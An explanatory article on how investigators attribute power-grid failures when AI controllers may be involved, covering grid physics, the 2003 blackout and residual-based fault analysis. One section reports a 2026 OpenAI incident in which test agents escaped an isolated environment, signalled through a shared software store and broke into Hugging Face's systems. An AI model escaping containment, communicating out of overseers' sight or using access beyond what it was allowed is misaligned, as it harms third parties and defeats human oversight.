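# Finding the cause of a power grid failure when an AI controller may be responsible

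## What do AI controllers do on a power grid, and how are failures investigated?

A power grid carries electricity from generators to customers over a network of lines, transformers and substations. Its operators are the staff who supervise it from a control room, and the grid company employs them. Operators have worked with automatic equipment for decades. Engineers used to write every rule the equipment followed, but grid companies have recently begun to add software that learned part of its behaviour from data. Such software is an AI controller if it chooses or issues commands to grid equipment. A controller's policy is the rule, learned or written, that it uses to turn measurements into commands.

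When a grid fails while an AI controller is helping to run it, investigators have to establish which component or actor caused the failure. This is called attribution, and it is separate from deciding who is legally responsible. Learned controllers still have little authority over live grids, so most of what investigators know about faults in automated systems comes from conventional software.

### Frequency, voltage and cascades

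Grids run mostly on alternating current, which has a frequency of 50 or 60 cycles a second depending on the country. The frequency holds steady only while generators supply as much power as customers use and the grid loses. If a large power station stops, the remaining generators slow down and the frequency falls. The inertia of the heavy spinning parts in conventional power stations slows this change, leaving more time to respond. Solar, wind and battery plants connect through inverters (power electronics governed by software) and contribute much less inertia.

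Engineers describe the balance at each point of the grid with the swing equation, which Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Stabilization in Power Grids through Controlling Line Admittances*, write as

mᵢ θ̈ᵢ + γᵢ θ̇ᵢ = Pᵢ + Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

Here θᵢ is the phase at point i, which is how far its wave runs ahead of or behind a reference wave at exactly the standard frequency. The inertia is mᵢ, the damping is γᵢ, and the power that the point generates (positive) or consumes (negative) is Pᵢ. The sum is the power arriving from neighbouring points. Kᵢⱼ is the product of the voltages at the two ends of a line and the line's admittance, which is how easily it carries current. When a line is disconnected, its K becomes zero and the phases swing towards new values. During the swing, the frequency differs from place to place.

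Voltage is a more local matter. Equipment tolerates only a limited range around its rated voltage. On a high-voltage network, the strongest influence on voltage is reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing net work and is measured in Mvar. Capacitor banks supply reactive power and raise the voltage nearby, while reactors absorb it and lower the voltage. Generators and many inverters can do either. Lightly loaded lines also supply it, so voltage tends to rise when demand is low. Reactive power doesn't travel well over long distances, so a distant plant can do little about a local surplus. Investigators of the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, which involved conventional automation, had to explain this kind of voltage rise.

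Protection devices automatically disconnect a line, generator or load when measurements cross a set limit. Each is set to protect one piece of equipment, not the grid as a whole. When an overloaded line disconnects, its power shifts at once to neighbouring lines, and one of those may then overload and disconnect too. High voltage can spread in the same way. When a generator that was absorbing reactive power disconnects, the voltage rises further and the next generator reaches its limit. This is called a cascading failure, and it can be over before an operator has read the first alarm. It also makes the cause harder to identify, because the device that finally cut off customers may have worked exactly as set.

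### From a measurement to a moving switch

Instruments in a substation measure voltage, current and the positions of switches. SCADA, the system that collects grid measurements and carries remote commands, brings these readings to the control centre. Phasor measurement units (PMUs) also take measurements, each with a precise time stamp. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications in Modern Power Systems* gives intervals of less than a second for PMU data and of seconds for SCADA data, so a controller that relies on SCADA can be acting on readings that are seconds old. Other software usually cleans the readings and estimates missing values before the controller receives them.

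The controller's policy then produces a command, such as one to connect a capacitor bank. In a cautious design, a safety check, which is a separate fixed program, blocks any command outside set limits. An operator may have to approve the command. SCADA carries it to the substation, a local device moves the switch, and the instruments report the new voltage.

The software's authority depends on the operator's place in this path. When the software only gives advice, the operator decides what to do and enters the command. With human-approved action, the software prepares the command but cannot send it until the operator accepts it. In closed-loop control, the software sends the command itself, and the operator watches and can override it if there is time. Many products can run in more than one of these modes, so an investigator needs to know which one was in use when the failure happened.

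### What was in use in 2026

The best-documented live system is in California, and it does not control anything. The California Independent System Operator (California ISO), which runs the grid for most of the state, reviews daily requests to take lines and generators out of service. The industry calls these "outages", though most are for planned maintenance and are unrelated to blackouts. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by California ISO staff members Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, describes a pilot of Genie, a tool that uses large language models to spot anomalies in new requests, find similar past ones and recommend next steps. The paper says Genie's suggestions would stay advisory. In July 2025, operators were still testing its four agents (programs that each handle one part of the review) separately, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage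 management pilot*.

By 2026 the tool was in production. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* recounts a talk in which the California ISO reported that the agents analyse more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night, before the human reviewers start work. The reviewers see the evidence behind each recommendation and keep final authority. Khuhro, a senior vice-president of Open Access Technology International, the firm that built Genie, gives figures for speed but no rate of missed problems or false flags. When the audience asked how to test for missed events, the panel recommended comparison with classical methods and keeping people in the loop.

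Some of the vendor's language overstates what the product does. Another of its executives told Latitude Media that California would be the first state to "actively manage power outages with AI", which a casual reader would take to mean blackouts. Khuhro's list includes "autonomous agents", but on their own these agents only analyse, monitor and advise. Genie could still contribute to a failure. If it passed two maintenance jobs that should never overlap, and the reviewer agreed, the grid would be weaker than intended the next day, and the relevant evidence would be in a report from the night before.

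Britain's project aims closer to real-time control but is at an earlier stage. The National Energy System Operator (NESO) instructs generators and batteries to turn up or down so that supply meets demand, and its Volta programme is meant to bring AI into that work. NESO's *The Volta programme* describes a central project, the Grand Optimiser, undertaken with Tapestry, a unit of Alphabet's innovation lab X. The project is meant to produce a design for how several optimisation programs would work together, an architecture plan, a roadmap and a mock-up of the interface. NESO's *Volta* registration for an "Advanced Scheduling Adviser" describes a smaller project to investigate whether AI could recommend generator schedules from a day ahead to four hours ahead. Staff now schedule generators through a largely manual 47-step process. NESO put £1 million into the project, which had a start date of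 May 2025 and a proposed end date of February 2026.

In April 2026, *System Security in the Era of Renewables and Balancing* (Woodhouse, 2026) still described Volta as a system to "develop and implement". Woodhouse's firm, AFRY, is one of NESO's partners. His diagram of the design runs from learned models of demand and generation, through a series of optimisers, to the operator's screen. It also includes a box for control signals, but does not make clear whether a person would have to approve them.

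Closed-loop control by AI software is closer to practical use on the customer's side of the meter. T&D World's *UK Trial Demonstrates Data Centers Can Adjust Electricity Demand Using AI Technology* (2026) reports a test at a London data centre in which software managed the real load of a 96-processor cluster during more than 200 simulated grid events. The software cut the cluster's demand by up to 40%, and in one scenario by about 30% within 30 seconds.

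In the United States, much of the other activity is assistance or preparation. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists uses of machine learning in operations and planning at grid companies such as ERCOT, which serves most of Texas. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the Energy Department is funding AI tools, not yet deployed, to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presents an alarm-assistance tool from the National Laboratory of the Rockies and lists obstacles, including extreme situations that were not in the AI's training data and a shortage of training data because confidentiality agreements restrict access to it.

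### Controllers that exist in simulation

Researchers have gone much further on model grids. In some of this work, a controller changes how lines connect inside substations, to route power away from an overloaded line. This is cheaper than paying generators to change their output, but there are too many possible arrangements to search by hand. Teams competed on this problem between 2019 and 2023 in a contest series called Learning to Run a Power Network. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) tested controllers on the contest's smallest grid, which has 14 substations and 20 lines. The best controller combined learning with a search that simulates the consequences of a switching action before choosing it. It kept the grid running for 98.43% of the test period on average, compared with 10.5% for doing nothing.

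That average includes simulations in which the grid failed early, and it uses the peak performance from each of four training runs. The controller also used written rules, such as leaving the grid alone when line loading is below a threshold. Zetto and colleagues conclude that pure reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) is not sufficient. In the contests, programs with no reinforcement learning repeatedly finished in the top three.

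Park and colleagues' controller adjusts the admittance of lines after one of them fails. It was tested on a simplified model with 54 points and 114 lines, although the abstract describes a test on a real UK power grid. Over 105 single-line failures, the controller reduced frequency swings by about 53% on average, but it made them slightly worse in one low-risk case. The model holds every voltage constant, so the test could not have revealed any voltage problems the controller caused.

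### Where suppliers would draw the line

*AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) proposes a rule for how much authority AI should get. It sorts applications by how much damage the controlled system could do, and treats generative AI (such as chatbots built on language models) differently from other machine learning. The paper came from a working group that included staff of ABB, Honeywell, Schneider Electric and other control-system suppliers. The International Society of Automation (ISA) hosted the group in support of research by Tim Roxey, a former security chief of the North American reliability regulator. The paper is not an official ISA position.

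| Criticality of the controlled system | Generative AI | Other machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Highest, where misoperation could start a cascading outage | Guides the operator, takes no action itself | May act in closed loop in place of the operator |
| Middle | Suggests actions, and the operator decides | May act on its own |
| Lowest | May take limited actions on its own | Full autonomy |

The group calls the person who decides whether to accept a generative system's suggestion the "command broker". It asks for extensive testing of generative models, but in high-consequence systems it would still require a human decision before they act. This is because the models may not be deterministic, so the same input can produce different outputs, and because formal methods, which prove mathematically that software behaves as specified, do not apply to them. When other kinds of machine learning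 are deterministic, the group accepts testing as part of the assurance that the software will perform as intended.

A repeatable controller, one that gives the same output for the same input, lets a tester confirm that a repair worked and lets an investigator rerun the minutes before a failure. But it can also make the same bad choice every time, and if it is a trained network like the one Park and colleagues studied, its designers may be unable to say in physical terms why it picked a line. Park and colleagues compared their controller's preferred lines with five physical properties of the grid, including inertia, damping and admittance, and found that no single property accounted for the ranking.

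Some of the working group's own material weakens its premise of determinism. It writes that a machine-learning algorithm can "learn" and adjust with use, so the same measurements may produce one command in March and another in June. The algorithm is then deterministic only while its version is frozen. Speakers on the panel that Khuhro describes advised against updating models on live grid data for much the same reason. The group also recalls that nuclear plants replaced printed circuit boards, whose logic engineers had tested rigorously, with software. That software ran well beyond 20,000 lines of code, which some consider the upper limit for formal proof, so the plants had to rely on performance testing instead. Such testing covers only the situations somebody thought to test, and a grid in trouble is often in a different one. Even ordinary deterministic software, then, had already become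 too large to provide the assurance that the word "deterministic" suggests.

In one of the briefing's invented scenarios, an operator named Jim sets the maximum load for an electric-vehicle charging station on the advice of an AI assistant. The assistant relies on a day-ahead forecast from a support vector machine, a standard and repeatable kind of machine learning. The forecast is wrong, the chargers draw too much power, and a local line disconnects. This happens even though the learned component is on the permitted side of the bright line and a human made the decision.

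The group describes a better safeguard from older practice, in which engineers wrapped the complex control devices of certain very high-impact systems in a simple logic device that they could test completely. This is a safety check in the sense used above, and it limits the damage even if nobody understands the controller's policy. Its weakness is that someone must know in advance which commands are dangerous, and on a grid that can change within a few hours.

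### Three ways for a command to go wrong

Suppose an AI controller controls the voltage at a 400-kilovolt substation by connecting either a capacitor bank or a reactor. On a sunny afternoon with little demand, the true voltage is 416 kilovolts and rising towards the upper limit of 420, so the reactor should be connected. Instead, the capacitor bank is connected, the voltage passes the limit, and a protection device disconnects a nearby wind farm.

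This could be an input fault, in which the controller received wrong, late or missing data. Perhaps the voltage reading had frozen an hour earlier at 385 kilovolts, a level at which the capacitor bank would have been a sensible choice. It could be a policy fault, in which the controller received the correct reading of 416 kilovolts and ran as built, but its policy still chose the capacitor bank. Its training data may have included few afternoons like this one, most of them followed by a steep evening drop in voltage. Or it could be an execution fault, in which the command issued or carried out differs from the one the policy chose. Perhaps the policy chose the reactor, but a technician had swapped two addresses in SCADA during maintenance, so the wrong switch closed.

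All three look alike on the grid because the capacitor bank connects and the voltage rises each time. To tell them apart, an investigator compares the true voltage from an independent instrument, the value that reached the controller, the command its policy produced, and the switch that moved, in that order. The first mismatch shows where to look. If everything matches but the command was still harmful, the investigator suspects the policy.

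Faults also combine. A safety check that forbids connecting the capacitor bank above 410 kilovolts would have stopped the policy fault, but it would have missed the input fault if it read the same frozen instrument as the controller. The policy itself might also be defective if it accepts an unchanging reading for an hour. The three labels identify where something went wrong, but they don't settle how to divide the blame.

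### How an ordinary investigation proceeds

Investigators first secure the records, because many devices overwrite their memory within days. They seek SCADA logs, PMU files, the event memories of protection devices, control-room telephone recordings, equipment settings and the maintenance history, often from several companies. Conventional logs usually record a command and the switch's response, but the values and software version behind a learned controller's choice survive only if someone arranged to keep them.

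Next, investigators align the timestamps. One plant's clock may run two seconds slow, and a SCADA system may stamp a reading when it arrives rather than when the instrument took it. In a cascade, where several devices can act within a second, errors of that size can make effects appear to come before their causes. PMUs serve as the reference, taking 30 to 60 samples a second with timestamps accurate to a few microseconds, according to *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure*. Investigators look for an event that every recorder captured, such as the sharp dip when a line tripped, and shift each record until the dips line up.

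Investigators use the aligned records to build a sequence of events, with a source and a margin of error for each entry. In the voltage example, the sequence might show the capacitor bank connecting at 15:02:10.4, the voltage crossing 420 kilovolts 0.3 seconds later, and the wind farm disconnecting half a second after that. This order makes the capacitor bank a possible cause of the voltage rise but doesn't prove it, because something else could have been pushing the voltage up at the same moment.

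Engineers can address that doubt with a simulation. They model the grid as it stood before the failure, feed in the recorded events and check whether the model reproduces the measured curves. If it does, they can remove one event and run the model again to see whether the failure still happens. This is called the but-for test. If the voltage stays below 420 kilovolts when the capacitor bank is not switched, the switching was necessary to the failure, at least in the model. A model can show only the kinds of failure that its equations contain, so one with constant voltages, like that of Park and colleagues, would never implicate the capacitor bank.

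The last step is to build a cause tree. Investigators put the failure at the top and the conditions that directly caused it below, then ask what caused each condition. The wind farm disconnected because the voltage was too high and because its protection device had a limit below that voltage. The voltage was too high because the capacitor bank connected while demand was low. The bank connected either because the controller commanded it to or because the controller's command was not delivered correctly. Each branch needs its own evidence. Investigators stop when they reach something a company could have changed, such as a setting, a procedure or a missing alarm.

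The inquiry into Jim's charging station shows how such a tree can end too soon. The SCADA operator infers an overload from the alarms, Jim checks his activity log and remembers the assistant's advice, and the team confirms that the chargers drew more power than was available. The team lists three findings: a system outside SCADA's direct control was making decisions that affected the grid, Jim raised the load based on machine-learning outputs that later proved incorrect, and he would have known sooner with a link to live SCADA data. These findings are useful, and a company can add the missing link. But the outputs could have been incorrect because the forecast received bad data or because it learned a bad rule from good data. The company would need to repair a data feed in one case and change the model in the other, and the team in the story never finds out which problem it had.

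## Why might operators miss a fault inside the automation?

Operators in a real control room may not suspect the software until it is too late to prevent a blackout, whereas the team that investigated Jim's charging station knew that software had advised him. The same software often supplies the operators' alarms and displays. If it has worked for years, they have little reason to doubt it, and they may be out of practice at judging the state of the grid without it. Several teams may also see symptoms without telling each other.

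The fullest account of how this happens comes from a 2003 blackout, which involved conventional software and no AI.

### Eighty-eight minutes without alarms

On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit an area of the United States and Ontario with about 50 million people. It began in Ohio, on the network of the grid company FirstEnergy. FirstEnergy's operators relied on an energy management system, software that processes SCADA readings, draws the control-room displays and raises an alarm when a line disconnects or a measurement crosses a limit. The table gives the sequence of events from the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

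| Time | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrives, and the alarm program then stalls | Apparently nobody |
| 14:20 | Remote terminals in some substations start to fail | Computer support staff, by automatic page |
| 14:27 | A 345-kilovolt line disconnects and reconnects | A neighbouring company, which phones FirstEnergy at 14:32 |
| 14:41 | The main server fails and a backup takes over | Support staff, by automatic page |
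| 14:54 | The backup server fails | Support staff, by automatic page |
| 15:05 | A 345-kilovolt line touches a tree and disconnects for good | No alarm at FirstEnergy |
| 15:08 | Support staff restart the main server, but the alarm program stays frozen | Support staff believe they have fixed it |
| 15:32 | A second line touches a tree and disconnects | No alarm at FirstEnergy |
| 15:41 | A third line does the same | No alarm at FirstEnergy |
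| 15:42 | An operator tells support staff that the alarms are not working | Both teams |

For about 88 minutes, the operators had no alarms and did not report losing them. The alarm program had stalled while handling a single event, and new readings piled up behind it until they overflowed its memory. Most of the energy management system kept collecting correct readings and sending them to neighbouring companies. An operator who knew that the alarms had stopped could have searched the screens one at a time for lost lines. But to operators who rely on alarms to learn of faults, a stalled alarm program looks the same as a grid with no faults. Engineers can set up such a system to warn operators when its alarms fail, but FirstEnergy's system had no such warning.

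The alarm program was still stalled when it moved to the backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. With both servers down, screens took up to 59 seconds to refresh instead of the usual one to three. Paper charts in the control room kept scrolling while their pens drew a flat line at the last valid reading, and the task force found no sign that any operator noticed. After the restart at 15:08, diagnostic checks correctly showed every expected process running, but the alarm program was producing nothing, and the support staff did not ask the operators whether their alarms had returned.

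The operators did receive correct information by telephone. When the neighbouring company, American Electric Power (AEP), called about the line that had disconnected and reconnected, the FirstEnergy operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant. Staff at a nuclear plant and at FirstEnergy's own eastern control centre also called about possible lost lines. The operators judged these reports against a picture of the grid that they didn't know was outdated.

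By 15:42 the repair had become risky. Support staff discussed a full restart with the operators, who decided against it because the grid was already precarious and they would have had even less information while the system restarted. The cascade spread across the region shortly after 16:00.

The 88 minutes are less certain because an operator's log has an entry at 14:14 about the loss of alarms, and the task force could not tell whether the operator wrote it then or added it later. If the operator wrote it at 14:14, that operator knew about the loss from the start and did not tell the others.

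*August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a separate report by NERC, the North American grid reliability body, attributes the blackout to the decisions and omissions of people and organisations and rejects "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation. The missing warning and the question nobody asked at 15:08 fit that account. But the technical cause still mattered, because other grid companies were running the same software and needed to know what was wrong with it.

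Displays can also mislead operators because someone has tampered with them. Stuxnet, malicious software that security researchers discovered in 2010, did not involve AI. It damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium-enrichment plant while the plant's monitoring screens showed recorded readings from normal operation. FirstEnergy's flat charts contained a clue, since real measurements fluctuate. Recorded measurements fluctuate too, so the plant's operators would have needed an instrument whose readings did not pass through the compromised system to notice the problem.

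### How engineers found the defect

Investigators quickly established which lines had failed in Ohio, but took much longer to explain the alarm failure. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) describes how about six employees of GE Energy, which made the energy management system, searched for the cause with FirstEnergy and a consulting firm. At first they could not rule out Blaster, an internet worm that had started spreading three days before the blackout.

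The team searched roughly a million lines of code in the alarm software and eventually found a race condition, an error that appears only when two processes happen to act in a certain order. Here, two processes could get permission to write to the same data structure at the same time. That corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into an endless loop.

The two processes could collide only within a window of milliseconds, so the fault almost never appeared in normal use. The engineers reproduced it in a Florida laboratory by adding delays to the code while feeding alarms to the program. They identified the defect about eight weeks after the blackout, and GE then sent a patch to more than 100 grid companies.

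This case was favourable for an investigator because the manufacturer had the code and cooperated, and a programmer could recognise the defect by reading the code. If a trained network issues a bad command because of what it learned, there may be no faulty line of code to find.

### What a good record is worth

A GE manager told The Register that the system had run for more than three million hours without triggering the bug. He doubted that more testing would have found it. An operator could reasonably have trusted the system because of that record, even though it didn't rule out a hidden fault.

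If a system runs for *n* hours without a failure, a statistical rule of thumb gives 95% confidence that its true failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n* per hour. After GE's three million hours without a failure, the rate could therefore still have been as high as about one per million hours. A hundred systems running all year accumulate 876,000 hours, so GE's record was compatible with nearly one such failure a year among its customers.

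Even that calculation is generous, because it treats all hours as alike. The bug needed an unusual combination of events and alarms, and most of the three million hours were probably uneventful. A learned controller can likewise run for thousands of ordinary days with almost no exposure to the conditions in which its policy is dangerous.

FirstEnergy's staff, however, told the task force that the alarm program had failed before, although not in this way, so past reliability does not fully explain what happened there. The staff had reason to check the program but no routine for doing so.

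Protection devices give a better idea of how often automatic grid equipment goes wrong, though most follow fixed settings and involve no AI. Engineers call it a misoperation when a device disconnects equipment it should have left connected, or fails to disconnect equipment when it should. The *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) from ReliabilityFirst, a regional body that works with NERC, explains that NERC calculates the misoperation rate by dividing misoperations by total protection operations.

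WECC, the reliability body for the western region, counted 53 misoperations against 1,223 operations in the last quarter of 2025, a rate of 4.3%. Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* reports a rate of nearly 6% in 2024 for the region overseen by the Midwest Reliability Organization, that region's lowest in six years. The rate for the whole continent may differ.

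At rates like these, an operator who assumes that a device acted correctly will be right about 19 times in 20. (The figure is approximate because some misoperations are failures to act.) The assumption is sensible in daily work but less safe after a blackout. As ReliabilityFirst points out, a misoperation can make an event much more severe, so misoperations probably account for a larger share of serious failures than of routine operations.

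The rates also don't show how many misoperations remained unexplained, which would matter more for finding the cause of a failure. NERC planned to publish its first annual analysis of misoperations by the end of 2026 (NERC, 2026). The analysis is meant to examine events in enough depth to help protection engineers, rather than track another rate.

Automation bias is excessive reliance on an automatic aid. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, studied it with students performing a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect, and others had only the instruments. The students without the aid did better at monitoring. Those with it missed events that the aid failed to point out and followed its wrong recommendations when fully reliable instruments contradicted the aid.

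The first kind of error closely resembles what happened in Ohio, where operators received no alarm and did not check for problems. But students in a simplified cockpit are a poor basis for estimating how often trained grid operators would make either error, because operators know their equipment better and have far more screens to check.

### Losing practice

Automation can also weaken the skills that people need when it fails, as *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues. Designers automate the routine work that kept operators in practice and leave them to handle the abnormal cases.

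*AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* tells an openly fictional story in which grid operators first find AI tools helpful, then come to depend on them, and finally let them control the grid's circuit breakers because the tools are faster and make fewer mistakes. The story illustrates how authority might shift from operators to AI tools through a series of reasonable decisions, but it isn't evidence of how quickly operators lose their skills.

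The Ohio case shows how hard it is to monitor a grid manually. Without alarms, FirstEnergy's operators would have had to continuously scan a large number of data points across many displays and decide which ones mattered. The task force listed inadequate operator training among the causes of the blackout. The operators may therefore never have had this skill, so the case doesn't prove that automation had eroded it.

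Operators who work with an AI controller may be most at risk of losing their sense of what a normal command looks like. Suppose the controller from the 400-kilovolt example has switched the capacitor bank and the reactor every day for three years. An operator who used to make those decisions would probably find it odd to see the capacitor bank connect at 416 kilovolts on a sunny afternoon, but a newer colleague may never have made one and so might not notice. Grid companies could preserve the skill through regular drills in which operators choose a command before they see the controller's choice.

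### Different teams, different evidence

At FirstEnergy, the support staff knew that both servers had failed and would have known that this stopped the alarms. Meanwhile, the operators were receiving puzzling calls about lost lines. The task force found no indication that the support staff told the control room about the server failures, either when they started work or when they finished.

The Midwest ISO (MISO), which coordinated reliability across several companies, including FirstEnergy, had a similar problem. It used a state estimator, a program that combines measurements with a model of the grid to calculate the grid's current condition. At 12:40 an engineer stopped the program from running automatically every five minutes so he could correct an error. He got the program working, but went to lunch without turning the automatic runs back on. At 14:02 a line called Stuart–Atlanta disconnected,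 and the model no longer matched the measurements.

At 15:08 the engineer worked out from the mismatch which line was missing and told the grid operators. They checked their outage schedule, which nobody had updated and which still listed the line as in service, and told him to keep the line in the model. The calculation failed again. MISO didn't learn that the line had been out for almost an hour and a half until a call to another grid coordinator at about 15:30.

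*AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* describes an invented charging-station case in which the evidence is split in the same way. The SCADA operator's alarm summary correctly shows an overloaded line, but not why the chargers were drawing so much power. That information is in a different system, which Jim uses to manage chargers and other small resources. He learns of the failure from an invitation to a meeting about it.

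Keeping Jim in the loop did not prevent this failure, but his memory of the advice is the only evidence connecting the overload to the forecast. The briefing mentions that his assistant could also have run in closed loop. Jim would then have had no decision to remember, and the investigators would have depended on whatever the software recorded.

The repair could also have hidden the cause. Jim reduces the charging load by hand while the SCADA operator reconfigures the grid and restores the line, all of which can be done without anyone knowing why the forecast was wrong. A busy company could easily have ended its investigation once the power was back on, since "overload" correctly described what happened.

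### When a developer did not suspect its own agents

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows how long an organisation can overlook its own software as the source of a problem. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents (language models that can use tools and act over many steps) in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. The agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

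OpenAI's technical report shows that signs of trouble appeared weeks earlier. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a shared software store as a message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a test run, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the software store crashed, responders discovered that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They closed the weaknesses they knew about, and testing resumed on 7 July. The leaders of incident response still did not understand why the message board mattered.

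The intrusion into Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to investigate suspicious activity on its own systems, but nothing yet linked that activity to the breach. On 20 July responders found the link, Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, eight days after the intrusion ended.

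Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a failure to notice or act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to a faster response. Its staff had seen several symptoms but treated them as a testing problem, a software outage and another company's breach. If a grid company's voltage controller disturbed a neighbouring network, its operators might make the same mistake and start by calling the neighbour to ask what had gone wrong there.

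### Automation also finds faults that people miss

Much of this evidence can also be used to defend automation. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force points out that no human could follow everything on a power grid at once, which is why control rooms need alarms. In Ohio, support staff learned from automatic pages that computers were failing, long before any operator complained. AEP's software showed at about 15:33 that the loss of one line would overload another, and a monitoring tool at MISO prompted a call to FirstEnergy about an overload. Monitoring tools at OpenAI raised alerts before and after the intrusion into Hugging Face. OpenAI also claims that the safeguards in its public products, which it had switched off for the tests, would have identified the activity as unsafe.

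Fewer automatic tools would therefore have left people with less warning. Often the tools worked, and the problems came afterward. Automatic pages at FirstEnergy went to people who could restart a server but were not watching the grid. At around 15:00, MISO's program for testing what would happen if a line failed showed several hundred violations, only some of them FirstEnergy's. MISO also received alarms for opened circuit breakers, but staff had to look up which line each breaker belonged to, and they missed the alarms.

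Automation that checks other automation is most useful when it runs separately and alerts somebody who can act. At FirstEnergy, a small program on another computer could have sent a test alarm every minute and sounded a buzzer in the control room if the alarm did not appear. The operators would have known about the alarm failure within a minute or two.

Such a monitor would not catch an AI controller that keeps issuing prompt, plausible and harmful commands unless it had its own estimate of the right command, based on measurements that did not come through the controller. Engineers would also have to decide how far the controller's command can differ from that estimate before an alarm sounds. If the threshold is too low, operators will face hundreds of warnings, as MISO's did, but if it is too high, the capacitor bank will connect at 416 kilovolts without an alarm.

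## Why can grid measurements fail to tell a controller fault from a network fault?

A voltage controller and the grid affect each other. When the voltage is high, the network may have raised it and the controller may have corrected only part of the rise, or the controller may have raised it itself. Voltage readings alone, however accurate, can't distinguish these explanations, and a short calculation shows why.

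### One voltage, two causes

Suppose an AI controller adjusts the reactive power of a large battery plant to hold a substation at 400 kilovolts. Let y be the voltage's deviation from that target in kilovolts. Let u be the controller's command in Mvar, positive when the plant supplies reactive power and negative when it absorbs it. Two equations connect them:

y = Gu + d

u = −Ky + f

G is the grid's response, the number of kilovolts the voltage rises for each extra Mvar. The network disturbance d is the voltage change that an outside event, such as the loss of a reactor elsewhere, would cause if the controller did nothing. K is the policy, here a single number for how strongly the controller reacts to a deviation. A learned policy is rarely this simple, but many behave roughly like this over a small range of voltages. The controller fault f is any part of the command that the policy and the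 true voltage do not explain.

Putting the second equation into the first gives y = G(−Ky + f) + d. Collecting the terms in y gives

y = (Gf + d) / (1 + GK)

The voltage therefore depends only on the sum Gf + d. With G = 0.05 kilovolts per Mvar and K = 60 Mvar per kilovolt, 1 + GK is 4, so the controller cuts any disturbance to a quarter of its size. The table compares a disturbance of 8 kilovolts with a controller fault of 160 Mvar.

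| | Network disturbance | Controller fault |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance d | 8 kV | 0 |
| Fault f | 0 | 160 Mvar |
| Voltage deviation y | 2 kV | 2 kV |
| Command u | −120 Mvar | +40 Mvar |
| u + Ky | 0 | 160 Mvar |

A voltmeter at the substation reads 402 kilovolts in both cases, and would do so for any combination in which Gf + d equals 8, such as a 4-kilovolt disturbance and a fault of 80 Mvar. But the commands are very different. After the network disturbance, the plant absorbs 120 Mvar to bring the voltage down. With the controller fault, it supplies 40 Mvar when the voltage is already too high.

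### What the command record adds

Rearranging the second equation gives u + Ky = f. The left side is a residual, the difference between what a device did and what a model of the device predicts. The residual is zero for the network disturbance and 160 Mvar for the controller fault, so engineers can use it to identify the fault without knowing G or d.

Investigators can also use residuals to narrow down the kind of fault. Suppose the controller issued its +40 Mvar command because a faulty sensor reported a voltage 0.67 kilovolts below the target when the actual voltage was 2 kilovolts above it. The residual is 160 Mvar when calculated from the actual voltage, but zero when calculated from the voltage the controller received, because 60 × 0.67 is about 40. The fault is therefore in the controller's input. If the controller had received the correct voltage and still issued +40 Mvar, investigators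 would look for a fault in its software or in how it sent the command.

The test needs a record of the command, but many grid recorders capture only voltages and currents. It also needs accurate clocks. If the voltage is rising by half a kilovolt a second and the two records are two seconds out of step, the comparison is off by 1 kilovolt, creating a false residual of 60 Mvar.

Above all, investigators need to know the policy, including its limits. Suppose the battery plant can absorb no more than 100 Mvar. The 8-kilovolt disturbance then leaves the voltage 3 kilovolts too high, and u + Ky is −100 + 180, or 80 Mvar. An investigator who didn't know about the limit would wrongly report a controller fault. A learned policy may have no formula to use, in which case investigators have to predict its output by replaying the recorded inputs through the same version of the software.

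A zero residual shows only that the controller followed its policy. If training had left the controller with K = 5, the 8-kilovolt disturbance would raise the voltage by 6.4 kilovolts and the controller would absorb only 32 Mvar. The residual would still be zero, because 5 × 6.4 = 32. To find a policy fault, an investigator has to compare the command with the one a sound controller would have given, and justify what counts as sound.

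### Estimating the grid's response

An investigator can test the network in a similar way by rearranging the first equation to y − Gu = d. The result is 8 kilovolts for the network disturbance and zero for the controller fault. This test is useful when a supplier won't disclose the controller's policy, because it requires only the voltage, the command and G. But G changes as lines and generators connect and disconnect, so the investigator has to estimate it for the day of the failure.

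When a controller is in the loop, plotting the voltage against the command and measuring the slope can give a badly wrong estimate of G. Suppose the controller is healthy and the network produces disturbances of 4, 8 and 12 kilovolts. The voltage deviations are 1, 2 and 3 kilovolts, and the commands are −60, −120 and −180 Mvar. These points lie exactly on a line with a slope of −1/60, or about −0.017 kilovolts per Mvar, but the true G is +0.05.

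The analyst has recovered −1/K, which describes the policy, not the grid. This value also has the wrong sign, implying that supplying reactive power lowers the voltage. Using −1/60 in place of G reverses the network test's results. The test shows no disturbance when the network was at fault, and a disturbance of about 2.7 kilovolts when the controller was.

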